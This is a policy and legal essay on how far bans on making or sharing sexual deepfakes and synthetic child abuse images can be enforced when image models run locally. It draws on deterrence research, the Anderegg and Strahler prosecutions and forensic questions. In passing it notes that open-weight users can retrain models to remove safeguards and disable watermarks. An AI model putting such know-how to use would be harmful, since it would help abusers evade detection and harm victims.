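# Enforceability as a test for rules on AI use when model weights are open

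## Rules on use, open models and what enforcement requires

Laws on artificial intelligence often forbid a particular use, such as making or sharing a sexual deepfake (an AI-made or AI-altered sexual image of a real person), whatever software is used. To enforce such a law, the authorities have to find out what somebody did. This was easier when people could reach AI only through a company's website, but developers now also publish models that anyone can download and run at home.

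A man in England copies a colleague's photograph from social media and has an AI tool turn it into a nude picture of her, without her consent. He commits an offence by creating it, even if he never shows it to anyone. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) traces that offence to the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025; earlier law covered only sharing such images or threatening to. If he used a website, the company behind it had the photograph, the instruction and the finished picture, probably with an account name and perhaps a card payment. It could have refused the request, kept a record or called the police. If he ran a downloaded model on his own laptop, the offence is the same and the picture may be identical, but nobody else knows about it.

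In the United States, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act 2025 covers distributing these images but not creating or possessing them, so neither version would breach it until he published the picture. How much of an offence happens in private depends on how the law defines it.

The ban on making the picture is a use-based rule, which forbids or sets conditions on something a person does with an AI system, whichever system that is. A model-based rule binds the people who build or release a model, whatever others later do with it. For example, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. De Gregorio (2025) argues in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that such duties fit badly once the public can download the model. AI policy has a standing dispute over which type legislators should prefer, and some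 new offences fall between the two. For example, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime in England and Wales to create, possess or distribute a program built with the intention of generating child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

### What changes when the weights are public

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what it produces from any given input. Most people use AI as a hosted service, where the weights stay on a company's servers and users send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. "Open-source" is a stricter term that also covers the training data and code, and De Gregorio notes that most open-weight models do not meet that standard.

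*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes what developers give up by publishing a model's weights. Users can retrain the model on their own data and remove its safeguards in the process. The developer cannot withdraw access or moderate what people do with the model. A site such as Hugging Face can take the files down, but those who already have them can pass them on. The French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it. Users can also run the model on hardware they control, so that no provider sees the prompts or the results, which is called local use. NTIA counts this as a benefit for hospitals and banks, which may not want to send confidential data to a developer, but also as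 a limit on anyone's ability to monitor misuse.

Local users seldom need to retrain a whole model. They can use an add-on file called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which changes a limited set of weights to adapt the model to a subject, a style or one person's face. According to Mai and colleagues, a few images and consumer hardware are enough to make one, and people share these files separately from the model they modify.

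In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the strongest commercial ones. The largest open models need data-centre hardware, so the authorities have a company to approach. Image generators good enough to fake a nude of a particular person are much smaller and run on a home computer with a decent graphics card.

### The enforcement chain

Punishing someone for a forbidden use takes several steps. Somebody has to notice the breach. Investigators have to connect it to a particular person, prove it to the standard a court requires, and get hold of that person, who may live abroad. Then a court or regulator has to impose a penalty. These steps make up the enforcement chain, and failure at any one of them ends the matter. If each p below is the chance of getting through a step, given success at the steps before it, then:

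P(punishment) = p(detect) × p(attribute) × p(prove) × p(reach)

Expected penalty = P(punishment) × S

S is the size of the sanction. For simplicity, the formula assumes that a court sanctions every proven offender.

As an invented example, suppose the authorities learn of 5 in 100 forbidden images, can name the maker in 60 per cent of those cases, can prove the case against 80 per cent of the people they name, and can reach 90 per cent of those. The chance of punishment is then 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.0216, or about one offender in 46. With a fine of £10,000, the expected penalty is £216. Even if the last three steps never failed, the chance of punishment would rise only to 0.05, because the authorities can't punish offences they don't detect. Raising detection alone to 0.5, which a hosted service with good records might manage, would raise the chance to 0.216.

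The average also hides differences among offenders. Suppose one maker in ten shares the picture, a victim, a friend or a platform notices half of those cases, and nobody learns of the pictures that are kept private. Average detection is still 0.05, but a man who shares the picture faces a chance of 0.5 × 0.432 = 0.216, while a man who keeps it to himself faces none. A ban on sharing can therefore be much easier to enforce than a ban on private creation, even when both are in the same statute.

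### Certainty against severity

If punishment is very unlikely, a legislature might try to compensate with severe penalties. This seems to work arithmetically, since doubling the fine raises the expected penalty as much as doubling the rate of detection.

The standard model behind that reasoning comes from a 1968 essay by the economist Gary Becker, which reappeared in a later collection. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects more utility from it than from anything else he could do with his time and resources. His expected utility from the offence is:

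EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the probability of conviction, Y is the offender's gain from the offence in money and satisfaction, f is the punishment in money terms, and U is the value he puts on each outcome. If he is indifferent to risk, only the product of p and f matters. Catching and convicting people costs money, so on this model a state facing such offenders would do best to let p fall towards zero and raise f to compensate. Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh punishment with a low chance of capture.

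Becker knew that people with experience of the courts believed that the probability of conviction, p, deters more than the sentence, f. In his model, a one per cent rise in p lowers an offender's expected utility in proportion to p × [U(Y) − U(Y − f)], and a one per cent rise in f lowers it in proportion to p × f × U′(Y − f), where U′ is the value of one more unit of money. The effect of p is larger only if U′ grows as the offender gets richer, which means that he enjoys risk. Becker accepted that implication and cited estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States in which the effect of p usually exceeded that of f.

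Later research supports the judges. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed it in 2013, and a summary from the US National Institute of Justice, *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), rates the certainty of being caught as a far stronger deterrent than the punishment. In a later chapter, *Deterrence*, Nagin narrows the finding, arguing that the certainty of apprehension deters and that the severity of what follows matters less. Tyler's *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024) ranks likelihood first, speed second and severity last, and adds that people's estimates of the risk often, though not always, affect how frequently they break rules.

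The formula treats every link in the enforcement chain, and the sanction too, as interchangeable. If Nagin is right, the early links, where someone notices the breach and identifies who committed it, matter more than the formula implies, and a long sentence deters little when the chance of receiving it is two per cent. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary crime, policing and prison, so applying it to people generating images at home is an inference, though a plausible one.

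In *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), Justin Curl and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein make the same argument about AI policy in general. They conclude that spending on monitoring and detection may deter more than higher statutory penalties, and that well-publicised cases may matter mainly because they make punishment look more certain. For individual users, however, they also suggest high statutory penalties to strengthen deterrence, which fits poorly with their own reading of the evidence.

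### Obedience without police, and enforcement without results

Enforceability is the authorities' ability to complete the chain often enough to matter. Compliance is separate, because people obey many rules that nobody polices. Parker and Nielsen, in *Compliance*, write that a person might obey such a rule because he agrees with it, respects the law in general, finds it easy to obey, or expects the people around him to think badly of him if he breaks it. Most people with a capable laptop have presumably never made a nude picture of a colleague, and fear of prosecution may be only a small part of the reason.

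Enforcement often relies on this goodwill. Gribnau (2015) observes that the Dutch tax authority, despite its powers, struggles to enforce a huge and constantly changing body of rules without some cooperation from taxpayers.

Still, willingness to comply has limits, which the Dutch study *Explaining Regulatory Non-compliance* (Elffers, van der Heijden and Hezemans, 2003) tried to measure. It analysed surveys of people subject to two laws, one on rent subsidies and one on farm chemicals. The surveys used randomised response, in which chance partly determines each answer, so respondents can admit to an offence without exposing themselves. What people stood to gain by breaking the rule, the social norms around them, and deterrence all helped explain who obeyed. Knowledge of the rules and a general habit of conforming did not. That is discouraging for a rule on private image-making, where the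 tool is free and nobody is watching, whereas officials inspected about a tenth of the farms every year.

Effectiveness is a separate question of whether the rule reduces the harm. Parker and Nielsen give the example of a firm that installs the technology a regulator requires but pollutes as much as before. With AI, a regulator might shut down a website that undresses people in photographs, and its customers might move to another one, which criminologists call displacement. The regulator would have enforced the rule fully, but the number of victims might not have changed.

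### Enforceability as a test of draft laws

Governments were asking whether they could enforce proposed rules long before AI raised the issue. In the best-known example, the Dutch justice ministry and the researcher Dick Ruimschotel drew up a list in 1994 of eleven factors that determine how far people obey a law. The manual *De ‘Tafel van elf’, een veelzijdig instrument* (Ministerie van Justitie, 2004) presents this "Table of Eleven" as a set of criteria for judging whether draft legislation is enforceable. The list also led to a yes-or-no questionnaire for legislators, meant to inform the feasibility and enforceability test that Dutch bills had to undergo.

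Five of the factors concern obedience without government pressure: knowledge of the rules, the costs and benefits of breaking them, acceptance of the policy, respect for authority, and control by other people. The other six concern the stages of enforcement: the chance that someone reports a breach, the chance of an inspection, the chance that an inspection uncovers the breach, the inspectors' skill in choosing whom to check, the chance of a sanction, and its severity. Elffers and colleagues define several of these as conditional probabilities, as in the enforcement chain. For instance, the chance of a sanction is the chance that a breach leads to one once the agency has detected it.

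The manual gives two examples that apply well to local AI use. Inspectors can easily check whether a farmer keeps banned chemicals in his official store, but they can hardly ever catch him spraying them, because he can do that anywhere and at any time. Oil spills are usually found quickly, but it is hard to find who caused them. Similarly, a deepfake on a private laptop is hard to detect, while one posted from an anonymous account is easier to find but hard to trace to a person.

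When the whole table is applied to local image-making, the specific weakness is that nobody routinely inspects private computers and there is no witness to report the breach. If an inspection did take place, it might well succeed, since the files are often still on the machine. The ministry warns against turning such scores into a calculation, because the weight of each factor is hard to measure and differs from law to law. The same caution applies to the 0.0216 above, which helps show where a chain is weak but should not be used as a forecast.

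An argument from principle also comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. *The Morality of Law* (1964) held that a system of rules must meet eight demands to count as law. The last is congruence, which requires officials to act in line with the rules they have declared. Poor detection does not breach this by itself, since a police force that cannot find offenders is not ignoring the rule. The problem arises when officials can reach only a few offenders, more or less by accident, and everyone else learns that the rule is not applied as written. Fuller applied the point to sex in private between consenting men, then a crime in much of the United States. He argued that one could reject the ban without settling the moral question, because nobody could enforce it properly and having it in law invited blackmail. The AI case is similar in that the act is private, but the woman in the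 fake picture did not consent, and she has an interest in the ban even if enforcement is patchy.

### Who else could carry the duty

When the authorities cannot deter offenders directly, they can put a duty on someone whose help the offenders need. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman gave the classic account of this strategy in a 1986 article, "Gatekeepers". A gatekeeper is a private party who can prevent misconduct by withholding cooperation, as an accountant does by refusing to certify false accounts. Kraakman thought the strategy worth using under four conditions: (1) the misconduct is serious and practicable penalties do not deter it; (2) gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it; (3) they can stop it reliably, whatever alternatives the offenders have; and (4) the law can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost. The third condition is the hard one to meet for open models,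 because a gatekeeper is of little use if offenders can do without its cooperation.

He also distinguished gatekeepers who act like bouncers, deciding once whether to let someone in, from those who act like chaperones and keep watch throughout. A hosted service can be a chaperone, but a site that offers models for download is at best a bouncer.

Legislators could place a duty on various actors, called enforcement points, which differ a good deal in what they can see once a model runs locally.

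| Enforcement point | What this actor controls | What remains under local use |
|---|---|---|
| User | The decision to make or share the image | Everything, but only the user knows |
| Platform (social network, messaging service) | The spread of images | Only images that someone shares |
| Hosted service | Prompts, outputs and accounts | Nothing |
| Developer | Training data, safeguards, the decision to release | Whatever the developer did before release |
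| Model-sharing site | Downloads of models and add-on files | Files not yet downloaded |
| Payment firm | Money for paid tools and subscriptions | Little, since downloads are often free |
| Device maker | Hardware and operating system | Checks on the device, at the price of watching every owner |

Curl and Rozenshtein map more of the supply chain, starting with chip designers and cloud companies. They see more value in targeting these concentrated parts of the chain when ordinary law cannot reach an actor. This may work for models that need a data centre, but it does little about models that run on gaming graphics cards.

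They divide responsibility by starting from the "least-cost avoider" principle in accident law, which places liability on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. For deliberate misuse, this is usually the user, who could have refrained. Kraakman's argument addresses cases where this approach fails in practice because the person most to blame is also the hardest to find.

### What a private user leaves behind

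Local use is private, but it leaves traces. A laptop may hold the model, add-on files with a person's name in the title, saved prompts and the pictures. Mai and colleagues use hypothetical scenarios to examine what investigators might infer from these traces. Some developers build an invisible watermark into the images their models produce, so a watermarked picture on a seized device could show which model made it. That would help distinguish someone who created the picture from someone who only downloaded it. Research is divided on whether further training removes such watermarks. De Gregorio is more pessimistic about attribution, because a person who has the weights can often disable the watermark and leaves no outside record of what they did.

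A harder case is a device that has an image generator but no prompts or pictures. To prosecute under the new generator offences, investigators would have to show what the program was for, and Mai and colleagues found no earlier prosecutions to draw on. Each part may also look innocent on its own. A general photo-editing model has many lawful uses, and an add-on file that reproduces one person's face may too, but together they can produce the forbidden picture.

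All of this assumes that the police have the device, and they need a reason to seize it. Download records rarely provide one. Sharing sites count downloads, and some developers ask for contact details first, but these records show at most who obtained a model. An image that someone has shared is a much better lead, because the victim may see it, a recipient may report it, or a platform may recognise it. In the United States, platforms that become aware of CSAM must report it to a national clearinghouse. Such a report, about images sent over Instagram, led investigators to the laptop in *United States v. Anderegg*.

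## An image model on a private laptop: United States v. Anderegg

Federal prosecutors accuse Steven Anderegg, a software engineer from Holmen, Wisconsin, of using an image generator on his own laptop to make sexual images of children who do not exist. They charged him with four offences. Investigators had the laptop, the images and the prompts, but in August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that prosecutors could not pursue the charge of keeping the images at home, because the Constitution, as the Supreme Court has read it since 1969, protects some of what people keep in their own houses.

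### From a message to a laptop

*United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) is an opinion of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. The case had not gone to trial when the court ruled, so the facts in the opinion are the government's allegations. Anderegg installed Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that turns written descriptions into pictures, on his personal laptop and added software components that extended what it could depict. In October 2023 Meta, which owns Instagram, reported that a user had sent such images by direct message to a minor's account. The sender had explained in the same conversation how he made them.

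Meta's report went to the CyberTipline, the national clearinghouse that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. Police linked the account to Anderegg and searched his home and devices under a warrant. They found thousands of images and the text prompts he had used, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*. In May 2024 a grand jury charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring obscene material to a child under 16. If convicted on all four counts, he would face between five and 70 years in prison.

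Nearly every step in the enforcement depended on that Instagram conversation. It gave Meta something to notice and the police an account to trace. In it, Anderegg also described his method, which is good evidence that he made the images. The judges do not explain how Meta spotted the images. Platforms can recognise copies of known abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints, but a newly generated picture has no known copy, so Meta probably relied on something else, such as automated classification or a complaint.

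Making the images had not alerted anyone to Anderegg. Quimbee's *United States v. Anderegg*, a case summary for law students, reports that police found three AI-generated images in his Instagram account and more than 13,000 on devices in his house, many of them sexual images of children. The three Instagram images, about 0.02 per cent of the collection, led investigators to the rest.

### If he had sent nothing

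Suppose that a platform, a recipient or a parent notices each image a person sends with probability q. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one of n images gives the sender away is:

P(detect) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With an invented q of 0.2 and three images, this comes to 1 − 0.8³, or 0.488. The true figure would probably be lower, because images sent in the same conversation are not really independent. Since n counts only the images he sends, the chance of detection by this route is zero if he sends none, whether he has made ten images or 13,000.

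Police might still have found the laptop another way. Quimbee's summary mentions sexually explicit chats with minors on the same account, which a child or parent could have reported. Someone at home might have come across the files. Online storage can also expose a person who otherwise keeps everything local. Bloomberg Law's *Dropbox Fine Print Consent Dooms Child Porn Conviction Challenge* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the same appeals court rejected a prisoner's claim that investigators had obtained the Dropbox files behind his conviction through an unreasonable search. American appeals courts disagree about whether a customer consents to such searches by accepting a company's terms of service.

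All these routes work only if the user does something besides generating images, or is unlucky. A man who ran the model, kept the files on one encrypted drive and talked to nobody would have given Meta and the police no reason to look at him.

Even when someone sends an image and it is reported, the report competes with many others for attention. The CyberTipline received roughly 36.2 million reports in 2023, the year Meta reported Anderegg, according to *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), an article from NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general. Meta's report was presumably easier to act on than most because it involved a child recipient and included an explanation of how the sender made the pictures.

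### Four Supreme Court cases

The First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution, does not protect obscene material. Under the test in *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if an average person applying community standards would think it appeals to prurient interest, it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and it has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

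*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) made an exception for the home. Police had found three reels of obscene film in Stanley's house, and Georgia convicted him of possessing them. The Supreme Court held that a state could regulate obscenity broadly but could not punish a person for merely having it in the privacy of his home. It also held that Georgia's wish to protect Stanley's mind from the films did not justify the conviction.

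The Court refused to extend this to sexual photographs of real children. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), it had allowed states to ban their sale whether or not they were obscene, because children suffer when the photographs are made and again when they circulate, and because sales pay for more abuse. The Court applied the same reasoning to possession in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990). Osborne had four sexual photographs of adolescents at home, and the Court held that Ohio could ban possessing them even there because the state was trying to destroy a market that harmed children, not to control what he thought.

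In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to images that only appear to show a minor, including computer-made ones. The Supreme Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) because Congress had not confined it to obscene material, and because no child takes part in making a wholly virtual image, so the reasons behind *Ferber* and *Osborne* did not apply. In 2003 Congress passed the PROTECT Act, which bans obscene images of minors, including drawings, whether or not the minor exists. In March 2026 the lawyers Hall and Carpenter (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, asked the Supreme Court to review a client's conviction under the Act for a hand-drawn cartoon on his computer.

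None of the four decisions dealt with images like Anderegg's, which were obscene, showed no real child and stayed in his house. Prosecutors conceded that the images did not depict an actual child and that nobody could link them to one.

### Why the possession charge fell

Prosecutors first argued that *Stanley* did not cover the case because the possession offence requires a link to interstate commerce. They planned to prove that link by showing that Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. The judges answered that Stanley's film reels had almost certainly crossed state lines too, in an opinion reprinted in full in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). Congress includes the commerce requirement to establish its power to legislate, and the requirement has little to do with what makes the conduct wrong. Prosecutors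 also argued that *Stanley* protects only pornography involving adults. The judges disagreed because the 1969 ruling depended on where the material was, not on what it showed.

*Stanley* had allowed compelling reasons to override the right, and the government offered four. The judges found that the Supreme Court had rejected all of them in 2002.

The government's first concern was that offenders may show such images to children to groom them for sexual activity. The judges accepted that abusers use obscene images in this way, but *Free Speech Coalition* (2002) does not allow the government to ban speech just because it makes a later crime more likely. Prosecutors also said that the images could make abuse seem normal to the people who view them. The 2002 decision had left room for this argument if the government could show a much stronger and more direct connection between virtual images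 and abuse, but the government brought no new evidence of one.

The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2021 that 43.9 per cent of people sentenced for possessing CSAM had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during that offence. In 2012 it had written that, according to most current research, viewing the material does not by itself cause people to commit sexual offences. Neither report establishes how viewing images that involve no real child affects people.

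A third argument was that banning virtual images would shrink the market for real ones. The Supreme Court had thought this implausible, because producers who could sell convincing computer images would have little reason to risk prison by abusing children.

The last argument was that AI images make enforcement harder because they have become so hard to tell from photographs. A defendant with real images can say they are fake, and investigators may spend their time looking for children who do not exist. The Supreme Court had held in 2002 that the government may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech, and the Seventh Circuit followed that holding.

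Critics usually argue that legislators should drop or narrow a ban that the authorities can't enforce. Here the government argued for a wider ban, saying that it could not enforce the ban on real abuse images unless it could also punish people for keeping virtual ones. The argument is stronger now than in 2002 because virtual images are more realistic. But accepting it would still let the state punish people who have harmed no child in order to make other prosecutions easier, and a court that did so would need to limit how far the argument goes.

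### The judges' misgivings

The three judges agreed on the result but expressed misgivings about applying a 2002 Supreme Court decision to current image generators. They followed it because lower courts must obey Supreme Court precedent even when technology has changed. Judge Lee wrote both the court's opinion and a separate one, which Judge Kolar joined, asking the Supreme Court for guidance in a suitable case.

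Lee recalled that two justices had foreseen the problem in 2002. Justice O'Connor warned that technology would soon make bans on real abuse material almost impossible to enforce. Justice Thomas thought that if that happened, the government might have a compelling interest in regulating a narrow category of otherwise lawful images. Lee noted signs that enforcement was becoming this difficult, including a warning that offenders may alter photographs of real abuse to make them look computer-generated.

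Lee also raised an argument that the prosecutors had not. Researchers have found hundreds of real abuse images in a major data set for training image generators. If developers or users want such images for training, demand for AI images could increase demand for real ones, and the reasoning in *Osborne* would become relevant again. *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally*, a statement from the child-protection group PACT, makes a similar complaint. The argument applies most directly to whoever collected the training data, or to someone who trains an add-on file with abuse images. It is less clear that a man typing prompts into a finished model creates any such demand, and Lee thought the record too thin to decide.

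### What is left of the case

The charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor remain. The court considered the possession offence only as it applied to Anderegg, and *Osborne* still allows punishment for keeping images of real children at home. *Free Speech Coalition* also left in place a separate federal ban on altering innocent photographs of real children to make them sexual, because nobody in that case had challenged it.

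For local use, the production charge matters most, since it is the only remaining one that covers what a person does alone. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* (2024) dates the alleged production to between 20 October and 28 December 2023. The Independent reported Anderegg's argument that *Stanley* gave him a right to produce obscene material at home as well as to possess it. District Judge James Peterson dismissed only the possession charge. The government appealed only that dismissal, so the Seventh Circuit did not decide whether private production has the same protection. Anderegg could raise the question again if a jury convicts him.

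If production stays a crime, the ruling does little for people who generate their own images, because they came to possess the images by making them. Someone who downloads images from another person is not clearly safe either, since the Supreme Court has held that the right to keep obscene material at home does not include a right to obtain it from others or move it across state lines. Prosecutors do lose an easier charge that doesn't require them to prove where the images came from. If Anderegg later won on production too, generating the images alone at home would be the legally safest way to have them, and it is also the conduct that authorities are least able to detect.

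State laws are also in doubt. Wisconsin added AI-generated images to its child pornography possession law in 2024, and a defendant is challenging the law on First Amendment grounds, according to WTAQ, a Wisconsin radio station. A federal appeals court's view on that question does not bind Wisconsin's courts, but it will probably carry weight.

The case may still reach the Supreme Court. *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026), a legal blog post from September, predicted that it would. In November, the free-speech scholar Calvert (2026) wrote in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the ruling showed a need for the justices to clarify the law. There is no sign so far that the government has petitioned the Court. The ordinary deadline, 90 days after the judgment, passed on 23 November 2026, but a justice can extend it by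 up to 60 days, and a request for rehearing delays its start.

### The broader offence in England and Wales

English law does not have this gap. Mai and colleagues explain that creating, possessing and distributing CSAM are all illegal in England and Wales, and that synthetic images count. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers any "pseudo-photograph", which includes photorealistic AI images. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 has a separate offence for cartoons and other images that do not look real, with a different threshold for what they must show. Neither Act requires an actual child to be involved. Possessing a manual on making such material is also an offence.

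English prosecutors therefore do not need to show that a realistic image is a photograph of a real child. Investigators still want to know whether it is, because a real child may need rescuing.

The two systems differ in another way for adults.

| Conduct at home | England and Wales | US federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Making sexual images of an invented child | Offence | Offence if obscene |
| Keeping those images | Offence | Protected, under the Seventh Circuit's ruling |
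| Making a nude image of a real adult without consent | Offence | No offence |
| Keeping that image | No offence | No offence |

Some US states go further than federal law.

A broader offence can make a private act easier to prove, but it does not help the authorities notice one. Using the invented figures from the introduction, but assuming that examiners can prove creation only half the time, the chance of punishment is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.0135, or one in 74. If possession is also an offence, and they can prove it nine times in ten, the chance rises to 0.0243, or one in 41. That is nearly double, but 40 of every 41 offenders still escape. Judging by the research on deterrence, a man deciding whether to try this at home will hardly notice the difference.

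Whether private possession is a crime matters a great deal once the police have the computer. In England, officers who seize a laptop in a fraud inquiry and find synthetic child abuse images can bring a possession charge without working out how the images got there. In Wisconsin, federal prosecutors would have to show that the owner made, received or passed them on.

### What examiners have to prove

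With sexual images of adults, examiners must first determine whether the picture shows a real person. An image of an invented woman breaks no law on non-consensual intimate imagery, and Mai and colleagues point out that official guidance does not specify how close a likeness must be. The answer depends partly on the technique. If someone swaps a real face onto another body, or has a model repaint only the clothing in a photograph, the victim's own face is still in the picture. If the model generated the whole image from text, any resemblance to a real person may be close, partial or coincidental.

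Software does not settle whether a generated image shows a real person. Mai and colleagues describe a test of six face generators in which, for every data set, some synthetic faces were similar enough, by a numerical score, to count as matches for real people in the training data. Reviewers who checked the matches found that some had no visible face, and they disagreed about others. Separate research found that human judgments of identity differ from computed ones. Investigators can sometimes identify people in photographs from tattoos, skin marks or the veins of a hand, but it is unclear whether generators reproduce such details faithfully enough for this to work. Often the best evidence will be more ordinary, such as the source photograph in another folder or a file with the victim's name on it.

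In the United States, the same question can decide which precedent applies. If examiners had identified a real child's face among Anderegg's images, the government could not have made its concession, and it would have had a much stronger argument that *Osborne* governed the case.

Next, examiners have to show that the owner made the image. For a picture of an adult in England, this can decide whether there was any crime, since making it is an offence and keeping it is not. The man who used his laptop to make a nude image from his colleague's photograph could say that he found it on a forum. Saved prompts, a matching model and a series of near-identical attempts would make that hard to believe. By the government's account, Anderegg's case was easy because his prompts were on the computer and he had described the process to the recipient. Someone who deleted the prompts and kept only the finished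 pictures would leave much less evidence.

An examiner might try to recreate the picture. An image generator starts from random noise, and the same model, prompt, settings and noise will normally produce almost the same result. Some programs save those settings inside the image file. A close match would be strong evidence that the image came from that setup, though not necessarily from that person. But the examiner would be generating illegal material again. Mai and colleagues raise the same objection to testing a suspect model by having it produce images of the victim.

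Where a seized device holds a model and no pictures, prosecutors might argue that the model itself counts as a collection of images. Official guidance in both countries treats data that can be converted into an illegal image as equivalent to the image, so offenders can't avoid liability by storing pictures in a zip file. But a zip file contains an exact copy of each picture, whereas a model's weights store patterns learned from many pictures. Mai and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to recover 350,000 of the most frequently repeated training images from a generator and obtained near copies of only 109. Recovering images may be easier from an add-on file trained on a few photographs. Tests for whether a particular image was in the training set also work better on such small files, but they still produce too many false matches for a criminal court to rely on them alone.

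## Prosecuting people who share deepfakes: the United States and South Korea

In September 2026 a federal judge in Ohio sentenced James Strahler to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors believe he was the first person convicted under the criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 law against publishing intimate images without consent that also requires platforms to remove them. Strahler spent about six months sending sexual images, some real and some AI-made, to the women in them, their mothers and their colleagues, whereas Steven Anderegg allegedly revealed his conduct in one Instagram conversation.

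### How the police found Strahler

Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims* describes how the case began. After a woman ended a relationship, she started getting texts from unknown numbers. Some included nude pictures she had taken herself, and others included pictures she had never seen, which showed her undressing or using the toilet. Then she received AI-generated videos of herself having sex with various men, including her father. She told her friends, including Strahler, who sympathised and offered to keep his phone on in case she needed him.

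Cole (2026) reports in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that the woman told police she and her mother had received 31 calls and texts in nine days. Officers in Hilliard, a suburb of Columbus, questioned Strahler two days after she contacted them, and he admitted sending the messages. In January 2025 they charged him with misdemeanours and served him with an order to stay away from her, and he went home. In April he began messaging her colleagues, using at least one picture he had already confessed to sending. She also got calls that appeared to come from her bosses' numbers. When officers examined his phone, they found two more women he had targeted. Others complained in June, and the local police passed the case to the FBI, which arrested him.

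The phone also showed how he made the pictures. Prosecutors listed more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on it, according to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio. He had posted more than 700 images to a website devoted to child sexual abuse, and had used the faces of boys from his community in some of his material. Investigators flagged another 2,400 images and videos on the phone.

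A web-based model runs on someone else's server, so the companies behind these tools presumably received the women's photographs and Strahler's instructions. The prosecutors credit complaints to two local police forces and mention no report from any AI company. The introduction's worked example assumed that a hosted service with good records might detect half of all breaches, but a service that makes its money from sexual images has little reason to look for them. Beck infers from the number of tools Strahler used and what he made with them that he sought out models for adult content. Kolina Koltai of Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, says in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* that it is often extremely hard to learn which service someone used without their device or browser history. Police who start from a victim's complaint may have trouble telling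 a hosted tool from a model on a laptop until they have the suspect's phone.

### What the new offence added

Strahler pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026 to three kinds of offence, two of which were crimes long before the Act.

| Charge | What it covers | Usual maximum | Federal crime before May 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberstalking | A course of messages or posts meant to harass or intimidate, causing fear or serious distress | 5 years per count | Yes |
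| Producing obscene images of child sexual abuse | Making the images, whether or not the child exists | 20 years | Yes |
| Publishing a digital forgery | Posting a realistic sexual fake of a real adult without consent | 2 years | No |

The new forgery offence can explain little of the 15-year sentence. Beck counts two cyberstalking charges, so the maximum for those and the forgery charge together is 12 years. At least three of the 15 years must therefore come from the charge over child-abuse images, which alone could have supported the whole sentence. The Act became law on 19 May 2025 and Strahler's campaign ended in June, so the forgery charge could cover only the campaign's last few weeks.

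Other defendants have received similar sentences without it. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Iowa (2026) reported that Jack Erselius, who made AI abuse images of real girls and stalked his victims, received 15 years under child pornography and cyberstalking laws. The defendant in *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, had altered pictures of real children, and investigators found him through tips about his messages on the app Kik. Cyberstalking law could already be used in cases with adult victims. *Chicago Man Sentenced to Four Years in Federal Prison for Cyberstalking*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois, describes a man who harassed six former partners and published a semi-nude photograph of one of them.

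The Act makes more difference when someone posts fakes of a woman and never contacts her. Cyberstalking requires a course of conduct and an intent to harass, intimidate or do something similar, and a man who posts fakes of an actress to amuse strangers may have no such intent. *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, describes two cases closer to this, the charges against Cornelius Shannon, 51, and Arturo Hernandez, 20, in May 2026. Shannon allegedly published at least 360 albums showing about 90 women, and Hernandez about 113 albums showing about 50, some of whom are not public figures. Each faces up to two years in prison. According to Beck, the FBI identified Shannon by matching his profile picture on the site to motor vehicle records.

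For an adult victim, prosecutors have to show that the defendant knowingly published the image without her consent, and that he meant to cause harm or did cause it. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* notes that the law does not define "knowingly" or "publish". If the image is a fake, a reasonable person viewing it as a whole must also be unable to tell it from an authentic one. Strahler's first victim noticed that the videos looked glossy and mismatched and that the body was not hers. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether images like these meet the test. A defendant who goes to trial could argue that his fakes were too crude to count, even though a crude fake sent to a woman's employer can do her a lot of damage. That argument gets weaker as the generators improve.

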